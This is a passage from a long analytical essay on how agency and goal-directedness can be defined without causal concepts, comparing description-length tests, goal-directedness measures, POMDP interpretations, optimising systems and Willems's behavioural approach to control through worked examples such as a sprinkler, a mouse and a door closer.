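|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
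| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device (92% probability) |

The third path shows that an agent can be inefficient. The triangle took almost twice as long as necessary, but the blue balloon was so hard to reach that the goal of reaching it still explained the path better than any reflex did. The random path corresponds to our random-number generator wired to a motor. Guessing 100 moves among four directions takes 200 bits, so neither description helped, and "device" won only because it wasted slightly fewer bits.

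The verdicts depend on which goals the observer considers. The switching triangle counts as an agent if the observer allows for a change of goal. If the observer assumes a single goal throughout, the agent description takes 133 bits instead of 44, and the triangle counts as a device. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the experiment did not test whether the wall-follower would count as an agent that dislikes walls.

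They also depend on what the observer can compute easily. When measuring the length of an agent's description, the observer counts the goal but not the planning needed to reach it. If devices can be arbitrary programs, one of them combines a planner with the agent's goal and behaves exactly as the agent does. Its description is longer than the agent's by a fixed amount, the length of the planner, and further observation can't widen the gap. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well, but then almost everything might look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on goals to compensate. They accept that the result is a subjective probability. More data will correct an observer's predictions, but it won't settle a choice between two descriptions that predict the same thing.

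The method is defined without reference to causes, but the observer needs something very like causal knowledge to apply it. To work out which way an agent would go if it wanted the magenta balloon, the observer has to know where each available move would lead, including moves the triangle never made. In the experiments, the observer had this knowledge from the map.

### Measuring goal-directedness

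MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this use of cause explicit. They also follow Dennett, but replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. On their measure, the better a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues a goal, the more goal-directed it is toward that goal.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. They then take whichever of these policies predicts the mouse best and compare it with guessing:

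goal-directedness = average log-probability of the actual moves − average log-probability under random guessing

For this mouse, the best prediction is "toward the cheese with probability 0.8". Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always runs away, because the goal predicts its choices just as well in reverse.

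The sprinkler controller from the introduction scores surprisingly high on this measure. On the 70% of days that are dry, an observer can predict from the goal of green grass that the valve will open. On wet days the goal doesn't help the observer predict anything, because the grass will be green anyway. The controller scores 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.49. If the goal also includes a slight preference for saving water, the observer can predict the wet days too, and the controller scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. By the definition of Kenton and colleagues, however, the controller alone is not an agent.

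If someone disconnects the hose, the score for green grass falls to 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed toward an outcome it cannot affect, and this is where they rely on a causal model. An observer who had only the records of the broken sprinkler, and didn't know about the rain, would see that the grass is brown whenever the sprinkler is on and green whenever it is off. Switching it on would look like a way of making the grass brown, and because the sprinkler is on 70% of the time, the controller would score 0.08 for the goal of brown grass. The observer uses prediction to judge whether the system has a goal, but needs to know about causes to work out what a system with that goal would do.

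When the system can observe everything relevant about its situation, hidden confounders are not a concern, and MacDermott and colleagues can compute the score without an explicit causal model. They still have to run various policies in the environment and measure the results, and they state that purely observational data is not enough.

They tested the measure in a windy four-by-ten grid with a cliff along one edge. When they made a policy more random, its score for the true goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero. In a second experiment, they kept the policies optimal and enlarged the goal. The score fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 18.9 when it was four squares long, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. When they instead used a computer search to find the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal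 policy always went to the nearest part of the goal, so it looked like the policy of an agent whose goal was only that part.

That result points to a more general difficulty in telling one goal from another. Kenton and colleagues could show that their mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese, by cutting the connection between the two. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure can't show this, because if the mouse's choices affect the cheese only through its position, the mouse will seem at least as goal-directed toward the position as toward the cheese. They treat this as an advantage, since it lets an observer find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. That helps in judging whether a system has any goal at all, but it is less helpful for predicting what the mouse will do when the cheese moves.

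One advantage of the measure over the earlier definition is that nobody has to sort the variables into mechanism and object-level variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the same mouse model can be written with or without those labels, and that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when the labels are there. But their own measure depends on which outcomes someone thinks to include. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

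### Interpreting a machine's states as beliefs

The tests so far consider only behaviour. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also look inside the machine, and they ask whether a description is consistent rather than which description predicts better. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision-maker who cannot see the full state of the world.) They assume that we know how the machine's internal state changes with each input, and they ask whether we can read each internal state as a set of beliefs about some hidden world. The function that assigns beliefs to states is called an *interpretation map*.

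When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the map must assign to the new state the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would give, starting from the old beliefs. To count as an agent, the machine must also produce outputs that are optimal for some goal, given those beliefs.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is just a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5, the machine gives output 2, and if it then receives input 1, the number changes to 0.648. Now imagine a world that is always in condition X or condition Y. After output 2, it will be in X with probability 0.5 if it was in X before, and 0.4 if it was in Y. It sends input 1 with probability 0.9 when in X and 0.4 when in Y. Someone who began by thinking X and Y equally likely would expect X with probability 0.45 after the output, and on receiving input 1 would revise this to

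(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

So we can read the machine's number as its degree of belief in X. The same holds for its other states and inputs, and its outputs are the best for a particular set of rewards in this imagined world.

As in the earlier definition by Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, the machine's beliefs may be wrong about the real world. Biehl and Virgo allow a machine with no outputs to have an interpretation on which it believes it is influencing the world. The causal content of this definition thus lies in what we take the machine to believe about its actions, whatever their real effects, so a sprinkler with a disconnected hose could qualify as an agent just as well as a working one.

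Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, and a system may have several interpretations. They ignore how the machine came about, so a trained policy that no longer learns can qualify on its own. They also require exact Bayesian updating, which excludes machines that only approximate it. They offer their definition as one example of how to answer the question and do not claim that all agents are rational.

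### Optimising systems

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* without using beliefs, utilities or a boundary between agent and environment. It is a system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. One example is a ball in a valley. Another is a team of builders together with their site and materials, because the builders put walls back if someone removes them at night. A satellite is not an optimising system, because it does not return to its orbit after a push.

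The definition excludes the rock in the pipe, which doesn't go back if someone moves it aside. It includes a room with a thermostat, which returns to its temperature unless someone converts the heater into a cooler. But it also includes the ball in the valley, which Flint does not call an agent. Goal-directed agents are a smaller class of optimising systems. They tend to have a distinct part that does the optimising, as a robot does when it moves a vase, and a tiny change can redirect them. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers could make it move the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place.

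Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone pauses the program with a debugger and overwrites the guess, the program still arrives at the same answer. Overwriting the guess looks exactly like a hard intervention on one variable, and Flint compares the later steps with what they would have been "if we hadn't intervened".

One can restate the definition without interventions, though. Overwriting the guess puts the program into another state within its basin, and from every such state the program goes to the square root of two. The claim that every path starting in the basin ends in the target region describes the system's dynamics, and adding "despite perturbations" doesn't change it. This reading also fits better with Flint's stipulation that an optimising system is physically closed, since nobody could use a debugger to change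 a closed system from outside.

The restatement removes the intervener but still refers to states that the system may never enter. If random disturbances push the program throughout its basin, an observer can learn the dynamics by watching. If they don't, the observer needs either an experiment or a law that covers the unvisited states. Whether such a law is a causal claim depends on what one thinks causes are. Even without the "do" operator, Flint's definition requires some account of what would happen if conditions were different.

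### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Other accounts base agency on what the observer fails to predict. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives a counterpart to his Kasparov example, in which a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he would predict the arrival just as confidently if the friend's house were in another part of the city. The obvious explanation is that the friend is choosing turns in order to reach the airport.

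A predictable result from unpredictable steps is not enough to identify an agent, because something that isn't trying to achieve anything can produce one too. In the thread *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a commenter on the essay pointed out that anybody can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will come up heads, even though no single toss is predictable.

If someone forces the first 100 of 1,000 coin tosses to come up heads, the later tosses do not compensate, and the expected total rises from 500 heads to 550. But if road closures force the driver to take several wrong turns, the driver finds another route and still reaches the airport. The driver differs from the coin because interfering with the steps does not change the result, which is Flint's criterion. The turns are unpredictable only because the passenger does not know the city, and a passenger who knew the roads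 would have at least as much reason to consider the driver an agent.

### Making unpredictability a requirement

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, do make unpredictability part of the definition. They consider a state S, an action A and the state that follows, S′. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is the average number of bits needed to specify a value. A system has agency if it meets three conditions:

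- *Choice:* the available state does not fully determine the action, so H(A | S) > 0.
- *Effect:* knowing the action helps to predict what follows, beyond what the state already reveals.
- *Asymmetry:* the forward uncertainty H(S′ | S, A) differs from the backward uncertainty H(S, A | S′). In other words, predicting the outcome from the state and action is harder or easier than working back from the outcome to the state and action.

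The third condition is meant to separate agents from ordinary physics. In 600 simulations of a double pendulum, a chaotic system that contains no agent, Hafez and colleagues found that forward and backward uncertainty were almost exactly equal. For trained policies controlling a simulated running robot, forward uncertainty was 0.56 lower than backward uncertainty. It was also lower in conversations between language models, under all the conditions they tried. They conclude that current AI systems have agency, but they reserve "intelligence" for systems that also monitor and adapt how they interact with the world.

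However, the third condition may add little to the first. Both uncertainties come from the same joint entropy H(S, A, S′), which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) = H(S′) − H(S, A)

If the system has settled into a steady pattern, S and S′ are equally uncertain, and the right-hand side becomes −H(A | S), the negative of the quantity in the choice condition. A steady system will therefore show no asymmetry if it has no actions, and will always show some if its actions are undetermined. The measurements fit this result, so they are weak evidence that asymmetry indicates anything further about agents.

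The random-number generator passes all three tests and so meets the definition, though it has no goal and nothing it does depends on what follows. Suppose it turns a dial with four positions one step left or right, and all four positions are equally likely. The current position doesn't help predict the direction of the turn, so there is 1 bit of choice. The turn determines which of two positions comes next, so there is 1 bit of effect. The old position and the turn together fix the new position, so forward uncertainty is 0. But the dial could have reached that position from either side, so backward uncertainty is 1 bit.

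A chess program that always plays the move it rates highest fails the first condition, because it plays the same move every time it faces a given position and so has no choice in the required sense. It also fails the second condition, which measures what an observer learns from the action, because the move is certain once the position is known. Yet the program's moves affect the game, as one could show by forcing it to play a different one.

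Under this definition, a machine can also gain or lose agency without becoming more or less capable. Hafez and colleagues count a language model's random sampling of words as choice, so the same model would stop being an agent if someone set it to always pick the most probable word. Similarly, a generator that computes its "random" numbers from a starting value no longer counts as having choice once the observer includes that value in the state. The statistics used in the definition may still be useful for detecting disturbances, though that doesn't bear on what an agent is. When Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot or its surroundings, monitoring these statistics detected 89% of the disturbances, compared with 44% for monitoring the reward.

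Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, defends a stronger requirement, intended for free will in a demanding sense. Before a free act, nothing may have settled which of the possible continuations will happen, and no predictor connected to the agent may already have identified it. A prediction that can't reach the agent doesn't violate this requirement. Because random noise could also meet it, Clech adds that the agent must be the source of the act. This would exclude the random generator, but it brings in a causal notion, which unpredictability was supposed to make unnecessary. Clech also notes that the philosopher Christian List's account of free will in AI requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control, but not unpredictability. List's account seems better for deciding which machines steer toward goals, because a reliable machine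 may steer very well without any randomness.

### Accident, adaptation and "as if" agency

The main objection to all the behavioural tests is that a system can pass them by accident. In the earlier example, a robot's ten moves gave odds of 64 to 1. If the sixteen goals correspond to sixteen different sequences, a robot that moves at random will match one of them with probability 16/1,024, or 1 in 64. Among 6,400 random robots, about 100 would look like agents. Each further move halves that number, so a long enough record all but rules out a match by luck alone.

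This predictive approach doesn't deal with behaviour that fits a goal without responding to it. For example, a robot playing back a fixed list of moves may reach the same door every day. Similarly, if a modeller treats the size of a rock blocking a pipe as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which stops the water, the rock gets the maximum score for goal-directedness toward stopping the water. Watching the rock for longer wouldn't reveal the error, but widening the pipe would, because the rock wouldn't change size to keep blocking the water. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that a true goal would still be useful for predicting the system's behaviour after an intervention, while a spurious one would be useful only in familiar conditions.

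*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes the converse point that an agent may fail by accident. The best poker player can lose because of bad cards, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency even when the body cannot carry out its instructions. The paper concludes that agency is a capacity to act under various conditions, and that inferring agency from outward behaviour confuses it with mimicry.

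In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret a system by imagining an environment and a goal for which its behaviour is optimal. They prove that for every deterministic behaviour there is an environment and goal for which it is the *only* optimal behaviour, because the system has no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. Optimality for some goal therefore can't distinguish agents from anything else, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for tests such as that of Orseau and colleagues. A partial answer is that a goal that merely lists the required moves takes as long to describe as the moves themselves, so describing the system as an agent has no advantage over describing it as a device. But that answer depends on how the observer measures description length, and McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework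 does not yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better.

They don't conclude that the project has failed. They aim to explain what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and they take no position on whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. A theory of the sense in which thermostats behave like agents is worth having even if thermostats lack something important. Like Dennett, they regard intentional description as a perspective that an observer may adopt, not an inherent property of the system. One can go further and say that as-if agency is all there is to find, because if two systems would behave identically in every situation, no prediction depends on which of them "really" has goals.

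This reply is convincing only if "every situation" includes situations that aren't in the records. The robot with a fixed list and a robot that looks for the door have the same records, but they will behave differently as soon as someone moves the door. McGregor and colleagues avoid this problem by making the strong assumption that their theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including sequences that nobody has ever given it.

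A theorist with a complete table of a system's responses could run the experiment of Kenton and colleagues on paper. To find out whether a thermostat would adapt to a converted heater, the theorist would look up what the thermostat does when the room keeps getting colder each time it calls for heat. For the mouse, the theorist would look up what it does after a long run of failures on the right. Neither lookup requires knowing the system's mechanisms. But an observer who has only a record of what happened can't fill in the rest of the table by watching the system longer under the same conditions.

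## Defining agents by inputs and outputs, or by neither

McGregor and colleagues assume a complete table of responses, which describes a system by its inputs and outputs. Some writers define an agent from such a description so that they don't have to settle first what causes what. The control theorist Jan Willems went further and argued that inputs and outputs are also the wrong place to start.

### Purpose and feedback

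As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the 1943 paper on purposeful machines grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor. The device had to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In the paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues recommend studying anything that behaves similarly through its inputs and outputs rather than its internal structure.

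"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by a series of divisions. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive otherwise, like the motion of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if one can interpret it as directed toward a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it isn't directed toward any final condition. Purposeful behaviour involves *feedback* if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo steers by such signals, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal to change the movement. Feedback is *predictive* if the object extrapolates, as a cat does when it runs to where the mouse is going to be. A bloodhound only follows the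 trail, so its behaviour isn't predictive.

The same categories cover animals and machines, which led Rosenblueth and colleagues to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in movement. A machine that overcorrects swings past its target by a growing distance each time, and patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

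The separation of purpose from causality was a response to scientists' distrust of talk about purposes. Such talk seemed to require a cause that came after its effect, as if the eventual explosion drew the torpedo toward the ship. Feedback removes the need for a future cause, since the torpedo responds at each moment to its present error. But feedback still seems to need ordinary causes, because the signals correct the torpedo only if it would have steered differently had the ship been somewhere else.

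### The agent function and Cartesian frames

AI textbooks commonly describe an agent by its *agent function*, which gives an action for every possible history of what the agent has perceived. The sprinkler controller's function has only two entries, one for a dry reading and one for a wet one. A relay, a microchip or a person could carry out the same function, so the description doesn't depend on the mechanism, and it doesn't separate agents from other devices either. According to *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), the usual model therefore adds a preference ordering over states of the world, which determines the action.

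*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) includes what actions lead to, which an agent function leaves out. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of an act and a state. In the paper's example, a driver chooses a route but can't control the weather, and each outcome has a number for how much she likes it.

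| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose the driver at first knows only the seaside road and the highway. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some act produces it in every state of the environment, and can *prevent* it if some act avoids it in every state. The driver can ensure an outcome of exactly 5 by taking the highway, but she can't prevent it, because the seaside road also gives 5 when it is cloudy. Once she discovers the country road, she can do both, so she controls whether the outcome is 5.

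The frame contains no causal arrows. The seaside road is slow in the rain, but the frame is the same whether the rain floods it or brings out more traffic. The frame specifies only the outcome of each combination of route and weather. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two acts as equivalent if they lead to the same world in every state of the environment. Different frames can also divide the same situation differently. The agent may be a whole corporation in one frame and only its sales department in another, with the rest of the firm belonging to the environment.

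### Systems without inputs

A function needs inputs, and in physics it is often unclear which variables those are. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems proposes treating a model as an "exclusion law" rather than a function. The modeller starts with every conceivable outcome for the variables, and the laws of the system rule some of them out. The remaining outcomes form a set B, which he calls the system's *behaviour*. If the system changes over time, the members of B are *trajectories*, complete histories of all the variables.

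The gas law, PV = kNT, relates the pressure P, volume V, quantity N and temperature T of an ideal gas, where k is a constant. If someone doubles the absolute temperature of the gas in a sealed rigid tank, the pressure doubles. If the gas is under a piston that carries a fixed weight, the volume doubles instead. An engineer would call temperature the input in both cases, but the output would be pressure in the first and volume in the second. If someone slowly compresses the gas in a water bath, volume becomes the input. The same equation holds in all three cases, and it only rules out certain combinations of the four quantities. Willems makes the general point in *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems*: "Laws do not state that one set of variables causes another set".

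A resistor is an even simpler example. If its resistance is 100 ohms, B contains every pair of a voltage V and a current I such that V = 100 × I. Connecting a 5-volt battery produces a current of 0.05 amperes, so voltage looks like the input. If a source instead drives 0.05 amperes through the resistor, it produces 5 volts across it, and current looks like the input.

Willems keeps inputs but derives them from B. Zerz (2008), in *Behavioral Systems Theory*, calls a variable *free* if, whatever course one picks for it, B contains a trajectory in which it takes that course. The inputs are the largest possible group of variables that are free together, and the outputs are the rest. For the linear systems that she surveys, the number of inputs is a property of the system, but there is often more than one way to choose them. The resistor, for example, has one input, which can be either the voltage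 or the current. Starting from sets still covers functions, because a function is a set of pairs. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, recover input-output systems as a special case in this way, and an agent function would be another special case.

When two systems are connected, they share variables, and a joint trajectory has to satisfy the laws of both. The battery allows any current but only 5 volts. The resistor allows any voltage and current with V = 100 × I. The only pair that satisfies both laws is 5 volts and 0.05 amperes, and those are the values when the two are connected.

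Arrows from outputs to inputs can't always describe such connections. Willems's example is a pair of water tanks, each with pipes that let water flow in or out. For each tank alone, it is reasonable to treat the pressures at the pipe ends as inputs and the flows as outputs. Joining a pipe of one tank to a pipe of the other makes the two pressures equal and the two flows equal and opposite, so it ties an input to an input and an output to an output.

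### Control as the removal of trajectories

In engineering textbooks, a controller reads sensors, computes a response and sends it to a motor. Willems's counterexample is the spring-and-damper device that closes a door. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, writes θ for the angle of the door, F for the force that the device exerts on it and E for the push of anyone passing through:

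Door: M₁θ″ = F + E

Closer: M₂θ″ + Dθ′ + Kθ = −F

Together: (M₁ + M₂)θ″ + Dθ′ + Kθ = E

M₁ and M₂ are the masses, D is the damping and K is the stiffness of the spring. A door on frictionless hinges can stand open forever at any angle if it has no closer. The closer removes every trajectory in which nobody pushes the door and it fails to end up shut.

A door closer measures nothing, so it fits the textbook picture only if we pretend that it measures the door's angle and computes a force. The computation would use the second derivative of the measured angle, which engineers avoid because differentiating amplifies noise. Real door closers don't have this problem. Willems concludes that control means connecting one system to another, with sensors and motors as an important special case.

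This gives a way to specify a goal without mentioning causes. The goal is a set of trajectories, and the designer looks for a controller that leaves exactly those. In the sprinkler's garden, four kinds of day are possible:

| Weather | Sprinkler | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | On | Green |
| Rain | Off | Green |
| Dry | On | Green |
| Dry | Off | Brown |

The goal "green grass" is the set of the first three rows. A controller connected to both the weather and the valve can achieve it by excluding the combination of dry weather and the sprinkler being off. If the designer also wants to save water, the goal shrinks to the second and third rows, and the controller must also exclude watering in the rain.

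A controller without a rain sensor can exclude less. It shares only the valve with the garden, so it can exclude "on" or "off" but not a combination of valve and weather. It can't leave exactly the three green rows, because keeping the second means keeping the fourth, which has the same valve setting. It can guarantee green grass only by watering every day.

*Achievable behavior by composition* (van der Schaft and Julius, 2002) proves that some controller will leave exactly the desired set of trajectories possible if two conditions hold. The system must be able to follow every trajectory in the desired set. And if two trajectories are compatible with the same course of the shared variables, the set must contain both or neither. The controller without a sensor fails the second condition, since "off" is compatible with both a green day and a brown one.

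For linear systems whose laws don't change over time, Willems gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. A controller can implement a desired behaviour (itself given by linear laws) if and only if

hidden behaviour ⊆ desired behaviour ⊆ realizable behaviour

The *realizable behaviour* is everything that the variables of interest could do if the controller imposed no restriction. The *hidden behaviour* is everything they could still do while the shared variables stayed at zero. *Control as Interconnection* (Belur, Julius and Willems, 2003) describes the two as the limits of performance and accuracy. Suppose the door has a loose letterbox flap. The flap can rattle while the door is still and the closer exerts no force, so rattling is part of the hidden behaviour, and no closer can prevent it. The handle moves whenever the door does, so swinging the door while the handle stays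 still is outside the realizable behaviour, and no closer can make it happen.

An example from van der Schaft and Julius shows how this can affect whether a specification is achievable. A car starts at the corner of a street grid. A driver who picks a direction at every crossing can implement any set of possible routes. Now suppose road signs control the car instead, and stand only at crossings whose coordinates are both even. The bottom street has no signs, so they can't stop the car from driving straight along it. The specification "never drive the length of the bottom street" is therefore achievable only with a driver.

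Their proof also shows how to build the controller, by connecting a copy of the system's own laws to the goal. A machine built this way would therefore contain a model of its surroundings, but the model would specify only what is possible and what is not, without arrows or probabilities. Lorch and Tan (2018), in *The Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, count the lack of probabilities among the limits of the approach, since B contains both freak accidents and everyday events without marking either as more likely.

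### A controller that makes it rain

The sprinkler's controller has to share the weather variable in order to respond to it. But then "it always rains" is set-theoretically a valid controller. It leaves only the first two rows of the table, and the grass is green in both. No device attached to a rain sensor could restrict the weather in this way.

Belur and colleagues discuss a starker case, a system with the law w″ = w that nothing outside can influence. Its trajectories combine a part that grows exponentially with a part that dies away. Connecting a "controller" with the law w′ = −w leaves only the trajectories that die away, so the system is formally stable. They conclude that set theory isn't enough and that the two systems also have to be compatible.

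Julius and van der Schaft, in *Compatibility of Behavior Interconnections*, call two systems compatible if, whatever the two have been doing, there is a time from which both can continue along a trajectory that satisfies the laws of both. The exponential system fails because once it has started to grow, it can't switch to dying away. They explain that a connection should affect only the future, and that "causality is the crux of this concept". They need little from causality, though, since the definition mentions only sets of trajectories and the order of time.

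Compatibility is too weak a condition to rule out the rainmaker. The garden's laws allow any sequence of weather, so endless rain can follow any past, and the connection is compatible. To exclude the rainmaker, the designer has to add a requirement that the weather stay free, meaning that the controller must leave at least one possible day for each kind of weather. The designer can write this requirement as a condition on sets, but knows to impose it on the weather rather than the valve only because the device can affect the valve but not the weather.

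### Is "input" another word for intervention?

That suggests an objection to every view in this section. If an input is anything that can be set from outside the system, then defining agents by inputs and outputs implicitly uses the concept of intervention.

Zerz's definition of a free variable avoids the charge because it requires only that certain trajectories exist, but as a result it can't distinguish a resistor from an amplifier. In a 10-ohm resistor, the voltage is 10 times the current. In an ideal amplifier with a gain of 10, the output voltage is 10 times the input voltage. Both systems consist of the pairs (x, 10x), and either variable is free in each. But applying 10 volts across the resistor will produce a current of 1 ampere, while forcing 10 volts on the amplifier's output won't produce 1 volt at its input. Willems acknowledges the difference and explains why inputs and outputs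 are natural for logic devices by using this same test, an intervention that imposes one variable to see whether the other follows.

Lorch and Tan consider a reply on Willems's behalf. An ideal amplifier isn't a law of physics, so the modeller could take the amplifier apart and describe each transistor, which might give a more realistic set of trajectories. That would take at least ten times as many components, but the direction might then follow from the larger set without the modeller having to specify it. The reply is reasonable for amplifiers but less helpful for agents, because nobody has a component-level model of a person. Lorch and Tan report that Willems himself listed the systems that his approach doesn't quite fit. The list includes human and animal reactions, devices that obey commands, and controllers that link sensors to actuators, which together cover most of what anyone has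 wanted to call an agent.

Cartesian frames face the objection more directly. In a frame for the sprinkler, the act "shut" leads to green grass in rain and brown grass in dry weather. The grass is then green only on the 30% of days when it rains, which is the result of padlocking the valve and not the 100% in the records. The frame gives the interventional answer because it pairs every act with every state of the environment, as if nothing about the weather had influenced the choice. Garrabrant and colleagues are open about this, since their most basic assumption is that the agent chooses freely among its acts. (One can also read an act as a mere index that picks out a distribution over outcomes, which bears on whether a machine can treat its own actions as evidence.)

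So the objection is largely right about frames, but they are still useful because they require only one kind of intervention, on the agent's act. Kenton and colleagues' experimenter must also be able to change the ice and the cheese, and needs a graph of how all the variables depend on each other. Someone who only wants to know what an agent can ensure or prevent doesn't need that graph.

### Which side is the agent?

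When a controller and its surroundings are connected, each receives what the other produces. The sprinkler controller takes in a moisture reading and outputs a valve position, and the garden takes in that valve position and outputs moisture. Willems (1998) notes that this is normal in control, where a mechanism usually selects a system's input in response to the system's outputs. But if the controller and the garden are just two coupled machines, it is unclear why we should say that the controller steers the garden rather than that the garden uses the controller to get watered.

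The formalisms don't settle which side is the agent. Every Cartesian frame has a *dual*, in which the agent and the environment trade places. In the dual of the driver's frame, the weather is the agent, with rain, cloud and sun as its options, and the driver's route is its environment. Willems similarly finds that the door and the door closer play completely symmetric roles as mechanical systems. He distinguishes them only because somebody attached the closer to the door for a purpose. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' decision to count a thermostat's designers as part of the agent, and it makes the distinction depend on causal history again.

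Some writers think a description with this kind of symmetry has missed something essential. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* cites a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues that lists "interactional asymmetry" among three marks of agency. The paper itself argues that only an asymmetric causal mechanism inside the system can explain how an act begins.

Energy might provide an asymmetry without such a mechanism. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, only an object that supplies its own energy can behave purposefully. The door closer wouldn't qualify, because the energy in its spring comes from whoever opened the door. But an energy supply is a poor test of whether something is a controller. In *Open Dynamical Systems*, Willems (2010) compares two kinds of car suspension, one with sensors and a powered actuator and the other purely mechanical. He counts both as controllers,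 and both have won Formula 1 races.

The predictive tests of the previous section offer a better reply. Suppose the driver takes the seaside road when it is sunny and the highway when it rains. Assuming that she wants a quick and pleasant journey helps to predict her choices, but no comparable goal involving her route would help to predict the weather. The frame treats both sides alike, but only the driver behaves as if she had a goal. The tests also give the right answer when two chess programs play each other. Each program is part of the other's environment and both behave as if they had goals, so a formalism that counted only one of them as an agent would be wrong. The reply assumes that someone has already decided where one side ends and the other begins, but the same question arises for causal definitions.

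### Who used the water?

A set of allowed trajectories may also leave out who did what. For example, a designer might translate the specification "Keep the lawn green without draining the neighbour's well" into the set of all trajectories in which the grass stays green and the water in the well stays above a certain mark. That set excludes trajectories in which the neighbour alone empties the well. If the neighbour's pump can empty the well whatever the controller does, no controller can implement the goal.

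The obvious remedy is to add variables. If the model includes the amount the sprinkler draws from the well, s, and the amount the neighbour draws, n, the designer can require that s never exceed 40 litres a day and leave n unconstrained. Sets can easily express such distinctions, which make up much of what we mean by "who did it".

But suppose the well yields 100 litres a day, and the sprinkler's draw s and the neighbour's draw n always add up to 100. The neighbour might take whatever the sprinkler leaves, or the sprinkler might take whatever the neighbour leaves. On a day when the sprinkler draws 60 litres and the neighbour 40, the sprinkler has deprived the neighbour of water in the first case but not in the second. The set of allowed pairs (s, n) is the same in both cases. The resistor example has the same ambiguity, but here the designer has a reason to care which case holds.

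Someone could find out by shutting off the sprinkler for a day. If the neighbour then draws 100 litres, the neighbour was taking the remainder. If the neighbour still draws 40, the total is 40, which violates the supposed law. A defender of Willems could fairly answer that the law was incomplete and that a better model would include the shut-off valve and the days on which someone uses it. With those days included, the two cases correspond to different sets. But the sets differ only because they include what happens when someone interferes with the sprinkler, which is the information that a causal model would have supplied.

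## Measuring influence between a system and its surroundings

In the well example, either draw can be calculated exactly from the other, but this does not show which depends on which. A definition of agency based on influence needs a measure that shows the direction of dependence. If such a measure works without the concept of cause, influence could replace cause in the definition. Otherwise, influence is only a way to quantify cause.

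The simplest candidate is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing an action reduces uncertainty about an outcome:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

If an outcome has two equally likely possibilities and the action determines which one occurs, the action and the outcome share 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can't use it to determine who used the water. It also has two flaws that are more basic.

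### Two cases in bits

The broken sprinkler from the introduction is on exactly when the grass is brown, because its hose is disconnected. If it rains on half of all days and the records leave out the weather, the valve and the grass share 1 bit of information, even though the valve has no effect on the grass. This is the most that two yes-or-no variables can share.

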